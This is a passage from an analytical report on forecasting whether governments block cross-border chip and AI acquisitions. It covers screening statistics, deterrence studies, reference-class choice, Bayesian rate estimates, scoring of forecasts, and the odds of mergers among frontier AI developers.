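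If *d* is the share of purchases dropped before filing and *r* is the recorded rate, the share that screening prevents is at most *d* + (1 − *d*) × *r*. With *r* at 4.3 percent, raising *d* from 10 to 60 percent raises this maximum from 14 to 62 percent. The answer for an unannounced deal therefore depends almost entirely on *d*, which no authority publishes.

Some buyers announce deals that most lawyers would have advised against. These deals are more like the 30 in the example that were dropped than the 70 that went ahead, and the government would refuse 20 of those 30, or 67 percent. The recorded rate is an average for buyers who thought they had a good chance of approval, so it probably understates the risk for these deals.

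The example also suggests why blocks come in bursts. Suppose the government toughens its policy without warning. In the first year the lawyers don't expect the change, so the companies file all 100 purchases. By the second year the lawyers know about the tougher policy, and the companies don't file the purchases they expect the government to block.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases considered | 100 | 100 |
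| Dropped on legal advice | 0 | 30 |
| Filed | 100 | 70 |
| Stopped | 23 | 3 |
| Recorded rate | 23% | 4.3% |

The recorded rate falls by four-fifths while the policy stays the same. The British figures fit this pattern, since five of the six deals that the government stopped came in the first of the three years, although with so few deals this could be chance. China may be at the start of a similar burst of refusals. Meta and SoftBank made their deals in 2025, before the first known prohibition by the Chinese security review, so their lawyers had no refusals to learn from. If later buyers stay away, China's recorded rate will fall even if the review office is no more lenient.

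### How deals drop out of the record

Some deals end because a government objects before anyone signs a contract. In January 2021 the Canadian retailer Alimentation Couche-Tard dropped a $19.7 billion plan to merge with the French supermarket group Carrefour after France's finance minister objected on food security grounds. The Chinese carmaker FAW abandoned talks over the truck maker Iveco after the Italian government signalled that it would oppose the deal. *Recent Policy Developments and Key Issues*, a report by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, gives these withdrawals as one reason why governments formally blocked only three large deals on security grounds in 2020, even as they tightened their laws. The public heard about these talks because the companies were famous. Similar talks involving a private chip start-up would probably leave no public record.

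Other buyers change their deals before filing because they fear a refusal. They can leave out a sensitive subsidiary, take a smaller stake or give up a board seat. The government then clears the deal without conditions, and the official record doesn't include the changes. Published counts of conditional approvals therefore understate how often screening alters a deal.

Confidentiality also hides failed deals, because CFIUS does not name the companies that file. Comparing two sources gives a rough idea of how much the press misses. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2025* (2025) counts 20 withdrawn deals at CFIUS for 2022, while its *World Investment Report 2023* (2023) names only three American companies whose foreign buyers gave up over national security that year. The 2023 report's list covers only deals worth more than $50 million, and some of the 20 were probably smaller or failed for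 commercial reasons, but the list very likely still misses several cases.

Finally, companies can close a deal without filing at all, and CFIUS pursues only a few of the unfiled deals it notices.

### Worldwide counts of failed deals

For several years UNCTAD counted the cross-border deals worth more than $50 million that companies dropped for regulatory or political reasons. It found 13 in 2019, worth a total of $87.3 billion. The table covers the next three years. Its 2021 breakdown comes from UNCTAD's published list of cases.

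| Reason | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Competition | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Other regulatory reasons | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Approval still missing | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Value | $12.4 billion | $47.1 billion | $70 billion |

Delays in getting approval ended 14 of the 50 deals, slightly more than security objections did, but the two categories overlap. UNCTAD lists the $1.4 billion Chinese offer for the Korean chipmaker Magnachip under missing approvals, but the buyer withdrew because the companies could not get clearance from CFIUS, which reviews deals only for security.

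UNCTAD's 12 security cases cover 11 different deals, because Shandong Gold's bid for the Canadian miner TMAC appears in both 2020 and 2021. UNCTAD describes them all as formal prohibitions, but its own case notes describe a formal ban in only three. In the other eight, the buyer gave up, for example after a minister objected or after CFIUS proposed conditions that the buyer would not accept. That is almost three informal failures for every formal ban, close to the ratio of seven to two at CFIUS in 2025.

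At least five of the 35 failed deals from 2021 and 2022, or one in seven, were for chip companies or their assets: Kokusai, Magnachip, Arm, Siltronic and Elmos's factory. The failure rate for chip deals cannot be calculated from UNCTAD's data, which do not include the number of chip deals announced.

Dollar totals are even less useful. UNCTAD (2019) found at least 20 takeovers worth over $50 million each that governments blocked or companies withdrew on security grounds between 2016 and September 2019. Together they were worth $162.5 billion, including $150.6 billion in 2018. Broadcom's $117 billion bid for Qualcomm presumably accounts for most of the 2018 total.

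Companies often cancel mergers for business reasons, so a cancelled merger is not necessarily a hidden government block. UNCTAD (2013) examined 211 of the largest cross-border deals that companies withdrew between 2008 and 2012, all worth at least $500 million, and found that 81 percent had failed for business reasons. At most 40 therefore failed for regulatory or political reasons, and competition policy accounted for 44 percent of those. These figures are old, and governments screen far more deals now.

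UNCTAD also collects screening figures directly from governments, and its *World Investment Report 2026* covers 22 countries, mostly for 2024 or 2025. Governments rejected 60 of 9,503 screened projects, or 0.6 percent. Among the 1,259 projects that got an in-depth review, they rejected 4.8 percent and changed or imposed conditions on 17.6 percent.

Moldova, a small country, made most of those rejections. It rejected 50 projects under an unusual law that also covers investments already in operation, particularly those of investors linked to sanctions. The other governments rejected 10 of 9,351 projects, which is 0.1 percent of all projects and 0.9 percent of those reviewed in depth. The 0.9 percent rate is the better one for a new purchase, and it is less than a fifth of the published rate.

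The same figures include 418 withdrawals. Japan accounted for 363 of them, one in eight of the projects it screened, and reported no rejections. UNCTAD does not give the reasons for the withdrawals. Officials may have persuaded investors to withdraw instead of rejecting their projects, in which case Japan's rejection rate of zero understates how often it blocks deals. But the withdrawals could equally be routine corrections to filings.

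As with the European totals, countries count different things. UNCTAD's *Investment policy trends*, for instance, reports Germany's prohibitions and conditions as a single number. UNCTAD warns that rejection rates may understate the effect of screening, because some investors never attempt a deal.

### Evidence that screening deters buyers

Economists can't observe the purchases that companies quietly dropped, but they can test whether bids become rarer after a government refuses a deal or passes a stricter law.

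*Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Dinc and Erel, 2013) uses hand-collected data on large merger attempts in the European Union from 1997 to 2006. It found that governments widely preferred domestic owners, especially where far-right parties were strong and governments were weak. Hostile government reactions made the targeted merger more likely to fail and deterred foreign companies from bidding for other companies in the same country. A single refusal can therefore prevent several deals, but the official record shows only the one that was refused.

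Much of the research on the United States concerns a 2007 law that widened CFIUS's powers over industries related to national security. SMU's *National security law deters foreign investment* (2020) summarises a study which found that about a third of the American companies in Compustat, a standard database of company accounts, fell under the law. The researchers compared the change in foreign takeovers in the affected industries with the change in other industries over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). Foreign takeovers of affected companies fell, mainly among those that did a lot of research, and the companies' market values fell too. Investors seem to have concluded that fewer foreign buyers would make an offer.

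The timing of the law weakens this evidence. The financial crisis began soon after it passed, and the Covid pandemic arrived just as the 2018 reform of CFIUS took effect, as *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* points out. Subtracting the change in other industries removes the effect of a crisis only if it affected both groups of industries equally. That paper instead uses individual CFIUS refusals, made on different dates, and compares companies similar to the blocked target with other companies. It argues that a refusal deters foreign takeovers of similar companies and lowers their share prices.

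Huang (2025), in *Shielding or Stifling*, also starts from individual refusals, using deals that CFIUS blocked between 2008 and 2017. After news of the first blocked acquisition in a sector, start-ups there produced 18.26 percent fewer patented innovations, and the effect lasted about three years. A likely reason is that many founders and investors expect to make their money by selling to a larger company, so losing foreign bidders makes a start-up less worth funding. An advantage of the design is that CFIUS reviews are secret, so the news surprises the market. But Huang measures patents, so the 18 percent is not an estimate of the share of purchases that companies dropped.

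The deterrent effect is much stronger for some buyers than for others. *Selective Scrutiny* follows technology deals from 2013 to 2023 and finds that, after the 2018 reform, Chinese companies sharply reduced their purchases of American technology companies, while buyers from allied countries were relatively unaffected. The reform may not be the only cause, since the Chinese government had begun restricting its own companies' foreign purchases in late 2016. Either way, Chinese buyers now seldom bid, and the few who do are probably those with the best prospects of approval.

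Merger control has a similar effect. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *(Un)Intended Consequences of Regulatory Enforcement in M&A* (2022), US antitrust action against a merger led to substantially fewer and smaller later deals among the ten or so companies closest to it in the same line of business. Companies may have chosen smaller targets to avoid an investigation.

These studies agree on the direction of the effect, but none estimates *d* for chip or AI deals, so a forecaster has to guess it. A few percent seems reasonable for a Japanese or British buyer of an American chip company, and more than half for a Chinese buyer.

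### Getting the technology without buying the company

Companies can also design a transaction so that there is no acquisition to review. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a $17 billion deal with Groq, an American start-up that designs AI chips. Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross, but did not buy the company. US merger rules generally treat an exclusive license as the purchase of an asset, which may need a filing, but not a non-exclusive license, which the owner can also sell to others.

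The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its licensing deal with the AI startup Groq to avoid antitrust review. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says that the department opened the investigation shortly after the deal was announced and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could fine Nvidia if it finds that the company mishandled the deal, but it is unlikely to try to undo it. An Nvidia spokesperson defended the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. The investigation became public only in September, nine months after the announcement, according to Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026).

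For Nvidia, the structure replaced the risk of a block before closing with a much smaller risk of a penalty afterwards. The deal does not appear in the official statistics as an approval or a stopped deal. A forecasting question about whether Nvidia would acquire Groq should resolve to no, although Nvidia got the technology and the founder. A question about control of the technology would also need to cover licenses and hiring.

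License-and-hire deals are less dependable across borders. CFIUS reviews investments, so a license alone normally falls outside its powers, but US export controls may still stop the technology from leaving. Britain can block a license, as it did with the University of Manchester's, and China can refuse permission to export the technology. These deals therefore work best for avoiding merger control when both companies are in the same country, as they were in Nvidia's case.

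Buying a minority stake is a second way to avoid a full review, and it has also become harder. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *President Trump expands CFIUS jurisdiction and powers* (2018), CFIUS does not define "control" by a fixed percentage or number of board seats. An investor has control if it can decide important matters, so a 15 percent stake with a veto over such matters may count. The 2018 reform also let CFIUS review some non-controlling investments in sensitive American businesses, according to Covington (2018). Investors from a few countries, including Canada and Australia, are exempt from that extension under certain conditions.

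A company that already owns part of a foreign firm can also fail to buy the rest. In 2022 the Chinese drug-services company Asymchem, already a shareholder in the American research firm Snapdragon Chemistry, tried to buy the remaining 81.8 percent for $57.9 million. CFIUS still reviewed the purchase, and Asymchem dropped it because the companies and CFIUS could not agree on conditions.

Relocating a company before a sale offers little protection, as Manus found after its move to Singapore. American law reaches at least as far, since CFIUS can review the purchase of a foreign company that has subsidiaries, branches or operations in the United States. Magnachip was Korean and its buyer was Chinese, but their deal ended because it lacked American clearance. To avoid review, a company would have to leave behind its staff, assets and technology as well as its registration, and the buyer might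 then no longer want it.

### Lists that exaggerate the risk

Official rates understate how much screening prevents because they leave out hidden cases. Lists compiled from news reports, such as the list of Chinese-linked AI and robotics companies, give rates that are too high because reporters are more likely to cover a blocked deal than an approved one. If a government stops 10 of 1,000 deals, and reporters cover eight of those and only 20 of the 990 approvals, a list drawn from the news shows a failure rate of 29 percent, while the true rate is 1 percent.

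Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, listed 22 large purchases of EU companies between 1999 and 2014, chosen because the national government had intervened. In 14 of them the debate centred on economic worries such as jobs or research spending, and most of those 14 deals failed. The list is useful for studying what governments object to, but not how often they object, because it leaves out the thousands of purchases that nobody disputed.

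The two errors affect different forecasts, so they don't cancel out. Hidden withdrawals matter most for deals that nobody has announced, and press bias for announced ones, where a forecaster who remembers Qualcomm, Arm and Manus will expect too many failures. The table of 24 well-known deals in the discussion of delays has the same bias.

A forecaster could build a better list by first collecting every foreign purchase of a chip company announced in a given period and worth over $1 billion, then looking up how each one ended. At that size, completed deals are as easy to find as failed ones. No such list exists for small deals, so official totals remain the safer starting point.

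## Choosing comparable cases and combining several reviews into one estimate

HieFo's purchase of Emcore's chip business belongs to four groups of deals, and the estimated chance that a president would undo it depends on which group is used. The chance was 0.6 percent among all the notices CFIUS received from 2023 to 2025, 2.7 percent among notices for chip makers, 3.3 percent among notices from Chinese investors, and perhaps one in five among deals that CFIUS had to ask the parties to file.

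Nobody can observe the probability of a single event, so a forecaster groups the event with similar ones and uses the group's rate. Statisticians call the choice of group the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) explains that it has no clean solution for a single case, because requiring an exact match would leave the group empty and each way of loosening the match gives a different rate. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the difficulty affects every main theory of probability, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief, so calling an estimate a judgment doesn't avoid it.

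### From all filings to one kind of deal

The last column gives the range of true rates that would fit the count, using a formula described below.

| Class | Outcome counted | Cases | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All CFIUS notices, 2023–25 | Presidential order | 4 of 649 | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.5% |
| Notices for makers of chips and electronic components, 2023–25 | Presidential order | 1 of 37 | 2.7% | 0.3% to 12% |
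| Notices from Chinese investors, 2023–25 | Presidential order | 3 of 92 | 3.3% | 0.9% to 8% |
| Notices from Chinese investors for chip makers, 2023–25 | Presidential order | 1 of at most 20 | At least 5% | 0.5% to 21%, if 20 |
| Chinese purchases of chip companies, 2014–18 | Deal failed at CFIUS | 5 of 13 | 38% | 16% to 65% |
| US and Japanese investments in Chinese-linked AI and robotics companies since 2021 | Chinese prohibition | 2 of 5 | 40% | 9% to 79% |

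The fifth row comes from the law firm Pillsbury's *CFIUS-China Scorecard*, which lists Chinese purchases up to September 2018. It counts 12 chip deals as cleared and five as failed. But the 12 include the purchases of Nexperia and the memory-chip maker ISSI twice each, and two deals with non-Chinese buyers, so eight remain. The failure rate is far above the 5 percent in the fourth row because the scorecard counts withdrawn deals as failures. It probably also misses some clearances that were not publicized, since Pillsbury relied on press reports and company announcements.

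The last row concerns a different government, which objects to technology leaving China, so it does not help predict what CFIUS will do. One of the two prohibitions in that row covered only the Chinese part of the business.

A common rule is to use the narrowest class that still has enough cases. This rule doesn't settle whether to use "chip makers" or "Chinese investors", because neither group contains the other. The forecaster needs the overlap, Chinese investors buying chip makers, for which the table has at most 20 notices and one order. It also helps to choose the class before looking at its rate, because a forecaster who tries ten classes can find one that supports almost any opinion.

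The percentage of blocked deals that involved chips doesn't show how often chip deals are blocked. Winston & Strawn's *What Dealmakers Need to Know About CFIUS and Semiconductors* describes approval as "incredibly challenging" for foreign buyers of American chip companies, and points out that three of the first seven presidential blocks (43 percent) involved chips. But presidential orders have followed only about 2 percent of chip notices since 2016.

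### Estimating a rate from a few cases

One order in 37 notices gives a raw rate of 2.7 percent. Raw rates from small counts can be misleading, most obviously when the count is zero, as it was for Belgium's 100 reviews.

A Bayesian estimate begins with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before any cases are counted, and then updates it with the cases. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for this purpose, because its two numbers work like imaginary past cases. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, also called the Jeffreys prior, the forecaster adds half a blocked deal and half a cleared one to the real count:

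(1 + 0.5) / (37 + 1) = 3.9 percent

The updated distribution is Beta(1.5, 36.5), which has a mean of about 4 percent. The middle 95 percent of it runs from 0.3 to 12 percent, so the true rate could plausibly be 1 percent or 10 percent.

The formula in most textbooks, the raw rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. It gives a range from minus 2.5 to 7.9 percent, and a probability can't be negative. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) tested how often the textbook range contains the true rate, which should be 95 percent of the time. When the true rate was 0.5 percent, close to the rate of presidential orders, the range contained it 94.5 percent of the time with 591 cases but only 79 percent with 592. They recommend the Jeffreys range or the similar Wilson range for 40 cases or fewer.

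The calculation also counts each of the 37 notices as a separate deal. If a quarter were second filings for the same deal, close to the share that Kirkland & Ellis (2026) give for recent notices, there would be about 28 deals and the estimate would be 5.2 percent. The correction is larger for Chinese buyers, whose lead in the 2024 notices disappears when each deal is counted once, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Trends, Tactics and Transformations From the 2024 Annual Report*.

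The prior also has a large effect because there has been only one real block. Adding half an imaginary block raised the estimate from 2.7 to 3.9 percent. A better prior would use what is known about similar deals.

### Partial pooling

A forecaster with several small classes could merge them and use one rate (complete pooling) or estimate each class only from its own cases (no pooling). Partial pooling gives each class its own estimate but moves it towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the class has few cases.

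A tutorial for Stan, a statistics program, illustrates this with 18 baseball players in the 1970 season. After 45 turns at bat each, the three best players had a hit 38 percent of the time and the three worst 18 percent. The average for all 18 was 27 percent. Over the rest of the season, the same top three hit 30 percent and the same bottom three 29 percent. Most of the early gap was luck, so the overall average would have been a better forecast for these six players than their own early records.

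The same idea applies to Chinese purchases of chip companies. Five of 13 failed, or 38 percent. Across all industries, Pillsbury lists 22 failures among 140 Chinese purchases, or 16 percent. Suppose the forecaster treats the wider class as worth ten chip deals:

(5 + 10 × 0.16) / (13 + 10) = 29 percent

The number ten is a judgment about how alike the classes are. Using 5 instead gives an estimate of 32 percent, and using 40 gives 21 percent. Given enough classes, a program such as Stan can estimate the number from how much the classes differ. Baseball players turned out to be much alike, so the number for them should be large. For foreign buyers it should be small because they are not alike. Presidents have prohibited Chinese purchases at more than ten times the rate of others.

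### Combining several reviews

Most large chip deals need more than one approval. This table gives a starting rate for each reviewer other than China's security review office.

| Reviewer | Class | Outcome counted | Cases | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Deals with a notice and an outcome, 2025 | Stopped | 9 of 156 | 5.8% | 3% to 10% |
| SAMR | Normal procedure, January to September 2026 | Prohibited or given conditions | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2% to 15% |
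| SAMR | Chip deals between foreign companies, 2021–25 | Given conditions | 5 of about 72 | 7% | 3% to 15% |
| SAMR | Chip deals, 2016–21 | Contract expired before approval | 2 of about 100 | 2% | 0.4% to 6% |
| EU governments | Formal reviews, 2024 | Blocked | About 13 of 1,286 | 1% | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| UK government | Called-in deals, three years to March 2025 | Blocked or undone | 6 of 162 | 3.7% | 1.6% to 7.5% |

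The ranges account only for chance, not for doubts about the denominators, which are serious for the two rows on chip deals at SAMR. The two expired contracts are Qualcomm's to buy NXP and Applied Materials' to buy Kokusai. The denominator for their rate is 100, made up of the 98 chip reviews that PYMNTS and Yin reported for those six years plus these two deals.

Suppose a deal needs three approvals, and the reviewers have a 5, 5 and 15 percent chance, respectively, of stopping it. If the reviews are independent, the deal clears all three with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.77, so the chance that at least one reviewer stops it is 23 percent. That chance falls to 15 percent if the two milder reviewers object only to deals the strictest one would also stop, and rises to 25 percent, the sum of the three, if no two reviewers would ever stop the same deal.

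Full overlap between the reviews is unlikely, and partial overlap has a fairly small effect on the total. Suppose China stops 15 percent of deals on average, the United States and a third reviewer each stop 5 percent, and relations between China and the United States are tense during a quarter of deals. In tense periods, China stops 45 percent of deals and the United States 14 percent. In calm periods, they stop 5 and 2 percent. The third reviewer's rate doesn't change. The chance that at least one reviewer stops a deal is then 22.4 percent, compared with about 23 percent if the reviews were independent.

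Whether US-China relations are tense or calm affects the estimate far more than how closely the reviewers' decisions are correlated. The chance that at least one reviewer stops the deal is 55 percent in a tense period and 12 percent in a calm one. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the largest single risk and the state of US-China relations before trying to measure the correlation.

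Some reviewers' decisions are linked. Retaliation connects Washington and Beijing. China let Qualcomm's contract to buy NXP run out during a trade war, and banned Nexperia's exports days after the Dutch minister intervened. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* notes that the Manus prohibition came several days before a possible visit to China by President Trump, while the two governments were negotiating over investment. Both governments can also worry about the same technology. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) advises investors in Chinese-origin technology to treat American and Chinese restrictions as one two-sided risk.

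Allied governments cooperate on investment screening, so an American objection to a Chinese buyer makes a Dutch or British one more likely. American officials talked to the Dutch about Nexperia before the Dutch acted. In 2025 the US Treasury helped allies set up and use screening systems, and the United States wrote investment-security commitments into trade agreements for the first time, according to CFIUS.

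Delays are also linked, and the multiplication does not account for this. Germany's ministry wanted to study SAMR's decision on Siltronic before making its own, and the contract expired while it was doing so. Two reviews that would each meet the deadline on their own can miss it if one waits for the other.

### Old cases and new rules

The simplest way to allow for change is to give older cases less weight. If a year's cases lose half their weight every three years, the nine presidential orders in 2,263 notices since 2016 count as 4.6 orders in 992 notices, and the rate rises from 0.40 to 0.47 percent. The rate for the last two years alone is 1 percent, but it is very uncertain because it is based on only four orders. The weighted rate is more current than the rate since 2016 and less uncertain than the two-year rate.

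Gradually reducing the weight of older cases is too slow when practice changes suddenly. In Pillsbury's list of Chinese purchases, 4 of 103 (4 percent) failed from 2014 to 2016, and 18 of 37 (49 percent) failed from January 2017 to September 2018. A forecaster in late 2018 who counted each older deal as a quarter of a case would still have estimated a failure rate of only 30 percent, so the older deals belonged in a separate class.

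Pillsbury splits the list at President Trump's inauguration, but for chip deals that is probably too late, because outcomes seem to have begun changing in 2016, President Obama's last year. After the corrections above, none of three Chinese chip purchases failed in 2014 and 2015, two of five in 2016, and three of five in 2017 and 2018. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Scuppers Another Semiconductor Transaction* (2022) also singles out 2016 as an intense year for Chinese chip investors, and mentions that Fairchild Semiconductor turned down a possible Chinese investment because of the CFIUS risk. A new government is a reason to check whether outcomes have changed, but the decision to start a new class should depend on the outcomes.

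A change of law is a stronger reason to discount older cases, because it can alter which deals a reviewer sees and what the reviewer may do. Germany began to require notification of chip deals in 2021, so German rates from before then describe a different set of deals. China's case is less clear, because in 2026 the government changed how it used its security review law but not the law itself. It had rarely used the review before, and *No more middle ground* (Tao, 2026) names only a few earlier known cases, such as the American firm Carlyle's 2005 bid for the machinery maker XCMG. After the Manus decision, the government wrote its practice of tracing a company's technology back to China into new rules, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*. That justifies giving little weight to the quiet years from 2021 to 2025.

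The overall intervention rate sometimes changes because the mix of deals changes. Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) highlights that notices for chip and component makers rose from four in 2024 to 17 in 2025, and that the share of declarations CFIUS cleared at once fell from 78 to 66 percent. If CFIUS stopped 20 percent of chip notices and 4 percent of all others in both years, the overall rate would rise from 4.3 to 5.3 percent with no change in policy.

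Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Takeaways* (2026) offers this kind of explanation for a rise in the share of notices that ended in a block, from about 2.9 percent in 2024 to 4.3 percent in 2025. But the rise is doubtful, because the Congressional Research Service puts the share at 4.3 percent in both years. Separate rates for chip deals and other deals would avoid mistaking a change in the mix of deals for a change in policy.

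### Testing the method

One can test whether narrower classes help by fixing the estimates at one date and scoring them against later outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The 207 notices from 2025 are a complete test set for presidential orders. The flat rate, based only on data listed for 2024 and earlier, is 7 orders in 2,056 notices, or 0.34 percent. The class method uses the 2023 and 2024 notices with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. Chinese investors had one order in 59 notices, for an estimated rate of 2.5 percent, and everyone else had one in 383, for an estimated 0.39 percent. Two of the 2025 notices led to presidential orders, against Suirui in July 2025 and HieFo in January 2026.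 Chinese investors filed 33 of the 207 notices, and CFIUS very likely counts both of these buyers as Chinese.

The flat rate scores 0.00961 and the class rates 0.00929, an improvement of 3 percent. Little improvement was possible, because blocks are so rare that even good estimates barely change the score. A forecaster who had known in advance that two of the 33 Chinese notices and none of the others would end in an order, but not which two, would have improved on the flat rate by only 5.5 percent.

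Outsiders can't compile a complete list of chip and AI deals, because CFIUS does not name the companies it clears. The next table scores six deals. Five of them closed or failed publicly in 2025 or 2026, and the sixth, Grab's purchase of Infermove, had drawn no known objection by December 2026. The flat rate is 4.3 percent, the share of 2024 notices that ended in a stopped deal. The class estimates also use only earlier data:

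- 29 percent for Chinese buyers of chip businesses, from the partial pooling above.
- 2.5 percent for chip mergers before SAMR, from two expired contracts in 100.
- 10 percent for foreign purchases of Chinese-linked AI and robotics companies, from no known prohibitions in four deals between 2021 and 2024.

| Deal | Stopped? | Class estimate | Squared error, class | Squared error, flat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
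| Synopsys, Ansys | No | 2.5% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Skyworks, Qorvo | No | 2.5% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| HieFo, Emcore's chip business | Yes | 29% | 0.504 | 0.916 |
| Sanan, Lumileds | Yes | 29% | 0.504 | 0.916 |
| Meta, Manus | Yes | 10% | 0.810 | 0.916 |
| Grab, Infermove | No | 10% | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Sanan, China's largest maker of LED chips, and a Malaysian partner agreed in August 2025 to buy the Dutch lighting company Lumileds for $239 million. They dropped the deal in 2026 after CFIUS found risks that no conditions could resolve, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't blocks China's largest LED chipmaker's $239 million bid*. Lumileds makes chips from gallium nitride, a material also used in military radar.

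The class estimates beat the flat rate because they singled out Chinese buyers of chip companies. They did poorly on Meta's bid for Manus, but so did most observers. The Associated Press, in OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), called the order unexpected.

Neither score is good. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, better than either method, but only because half of these six deals failed, and they are on the list because they made the news. If the list also included 50 ordinary chip mergers that closed, the class estimates would score 0.03, the flat rate 0.05 and the constant 50 percent still 0.25. The comparison supports using the buyer's nationality and the target's industry, but it can't show whether 29 percent is correct.

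If the target is publicly traded, its share price is the other natural benchmark, because it implies a probability that the deal will close. Suppose the offer is $100 a share and the shares would fall to $70 without it. If they now trade at $91, the implied chance of closing is (91 − 70) / (100 − 70), or 70 percent. The $70 is a guess, and the 30 percent risk of failure includes causes unrelated to government action.

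Share prices could not have helped predict the three stopped deals in the table, because Manus and Lumileds were private companies and HieFo had already bought one division of Emcore when the order came. Ansys and Qorvo were the only listed targets, and both deals closed, Qorvo's in October 2026. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can cover private targets, but they tend to open only when a deal is already in the news. For a large listed target, a forecaster should usually prefer the market's odds to any base rate, because traders know the base rates too. For a start-up or an unannounced purchase, the base rate may be all a forecaster has.

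### Objections to the method

The narrowest classes mostly have too few deals for a precise estimate. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 185 deals to tell a true rate of 10 percent from one of 5 percent, and there are only 24 well-known chip deals since 2015. But a small sample can still be enough to detect a large difference. The range for Chinese purchases of chip companies, 16 to 65 percent, lies wholly above the range of 3 to 10 percent for all deals at CFIUS in 2025. Roth and Tolbert point out that one outcome can't show that a forecast of 30 percent was wrong, but many outcomes can. If two methods often disagree, a forecaster can collect the cases where they disagree and see which method was closer. Anyone who regularly forecasts screening decisions should therefore keep every estimate, including those for routine deals.

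Forecasts can also change what they predict, because buyers who expect a refusal tend not to bid. ION Analytics, a financial news and data company, counted at least ten deals that companies publicly abandoned over national security in 2018, but only two linked to CFIUS in a later two-year period. Some of that drop must come from buyers who stopped trying. A warning that approval is nearly impossible may also put off Japanese or Dutch buyers, whose record is good. A base rate therefore describes deals that buyers pursued under the advice of the time, and it needs updating when the advice changes. This problem develops over years, so it matters little for a deal already announced.

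The details of a deal sometimes matter more than the base rate. If CFIUS has told the parties that no conditions would be enough, the share of similar deals that failed last year is irrelevant. Ordinary details call for a smaller adjustment, which the forecaster can calculate with Bayes' rule. This means converting the base rate to odds and multiplying them by how much more common the detail is among stopped deals than among cleared ones.

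Sanan's bid for Lumileds is an example, because CFIUS had already objected to a Chinese purchase of the company in 2016. A 29 percent chance that the bid would fail is odds of 0.41 to 1. If a previous refusal of the same target is three times as common among stopped deals as among cleared ones, the odds rise to 1.2 to 1, or 55 percent. The multiplier of three is a guess, but a multiplier of two gives 45 percent and five gives 67 percent, so even a rough guess improves on leaving out the earlier objection.

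Optimistic details, such as the draft approval in the Elmos case or SoftBank's confidence a week before the Chinese ban, should get smaller multipliers because they come from officials who can change their minds or from the parties to the deal.

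## What the rates imply for consolidation among frontier AI developers

The chance that two AI developers merge is the chance that they agree on a deal multiplied by the chance that an agreed deal closes. Review records are useful almost entirely for estimating the chance of closing, and the table shows how little that estimate can change a merger forecast.

| Chance that the companies agree | Governments stop no deals | Governments stop 10% | Governments stop 30% |
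|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 30% | 30% | 27% | 21% |

A forecaster who can't say whether the chance of an agreement is 2 percent or 30 percent is uncertain by a factor of 15. Learning that governments stop one deal in ten lowers the forecast chance of a completed deal by only a tenth in either case.

There is little historical evidence on how likely leading AI developers are to agree to merge. No two under separate control have merged since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and two approaches are publicly known. OpenAI's board raised a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, days after it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and the board rejected the offer within days. Governments played no part in either failure.

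There have been no mergers among frontier developers in about four years. Using the Jeffreys prior for events counted over time, which adds half a merger to the count, the chance of at least one by the end of 2028 is 19 percent, but anything from almost zero to 73 percent would fit the record. The size of the companies is a reason to favor the low end. The largest merger on record, SpaceX's purchase of Musk's AI company xAI, valued xAI at about $250 billion, and Musk controlled both companies. OpenAI was worth more than three times as much in March 2026.

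Delay matters more than refusal when a forecast has a deadline. Suppose an agreement is equally likely in each of the 25 months from December 2026 to December 2028. If reviews take two months, the 92 percent of deals agreed in the first 23 months can close in time. If reviews take a year, only 52 percent can. A year-long review would therefore make almost half of the possible mergers miss the deadline, nearly five times as many as a 10 percent stopping rate would prevent.

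### The leading developers and their foreign investors

The strongest models come from American companies, followed by Chinese developers. According to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026), Cohere and the French company Mistral are the only leading AI labs based outside the United States and China.

| Developer | Home | Main foreign investors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | SoftBank (Japan), MGX (United Arab Emirates) |
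| Anthropic | United States, listed since November 2026 | GIC (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority, MGX |
| Google and Meta | United States, listed | Ordinary shareholders |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | United States, listed since June 2026 | Gulf funds that had backed xAI |
| Mistral | France | ASML (Netherlands), Nvidia and American venture funds |
| Cohere | Canada | Nvidia and AMD (United States) |
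| Zhipu | China | Prosperity7 (Saudi Arabia) |
| DeepSeek | China | None publicly known |

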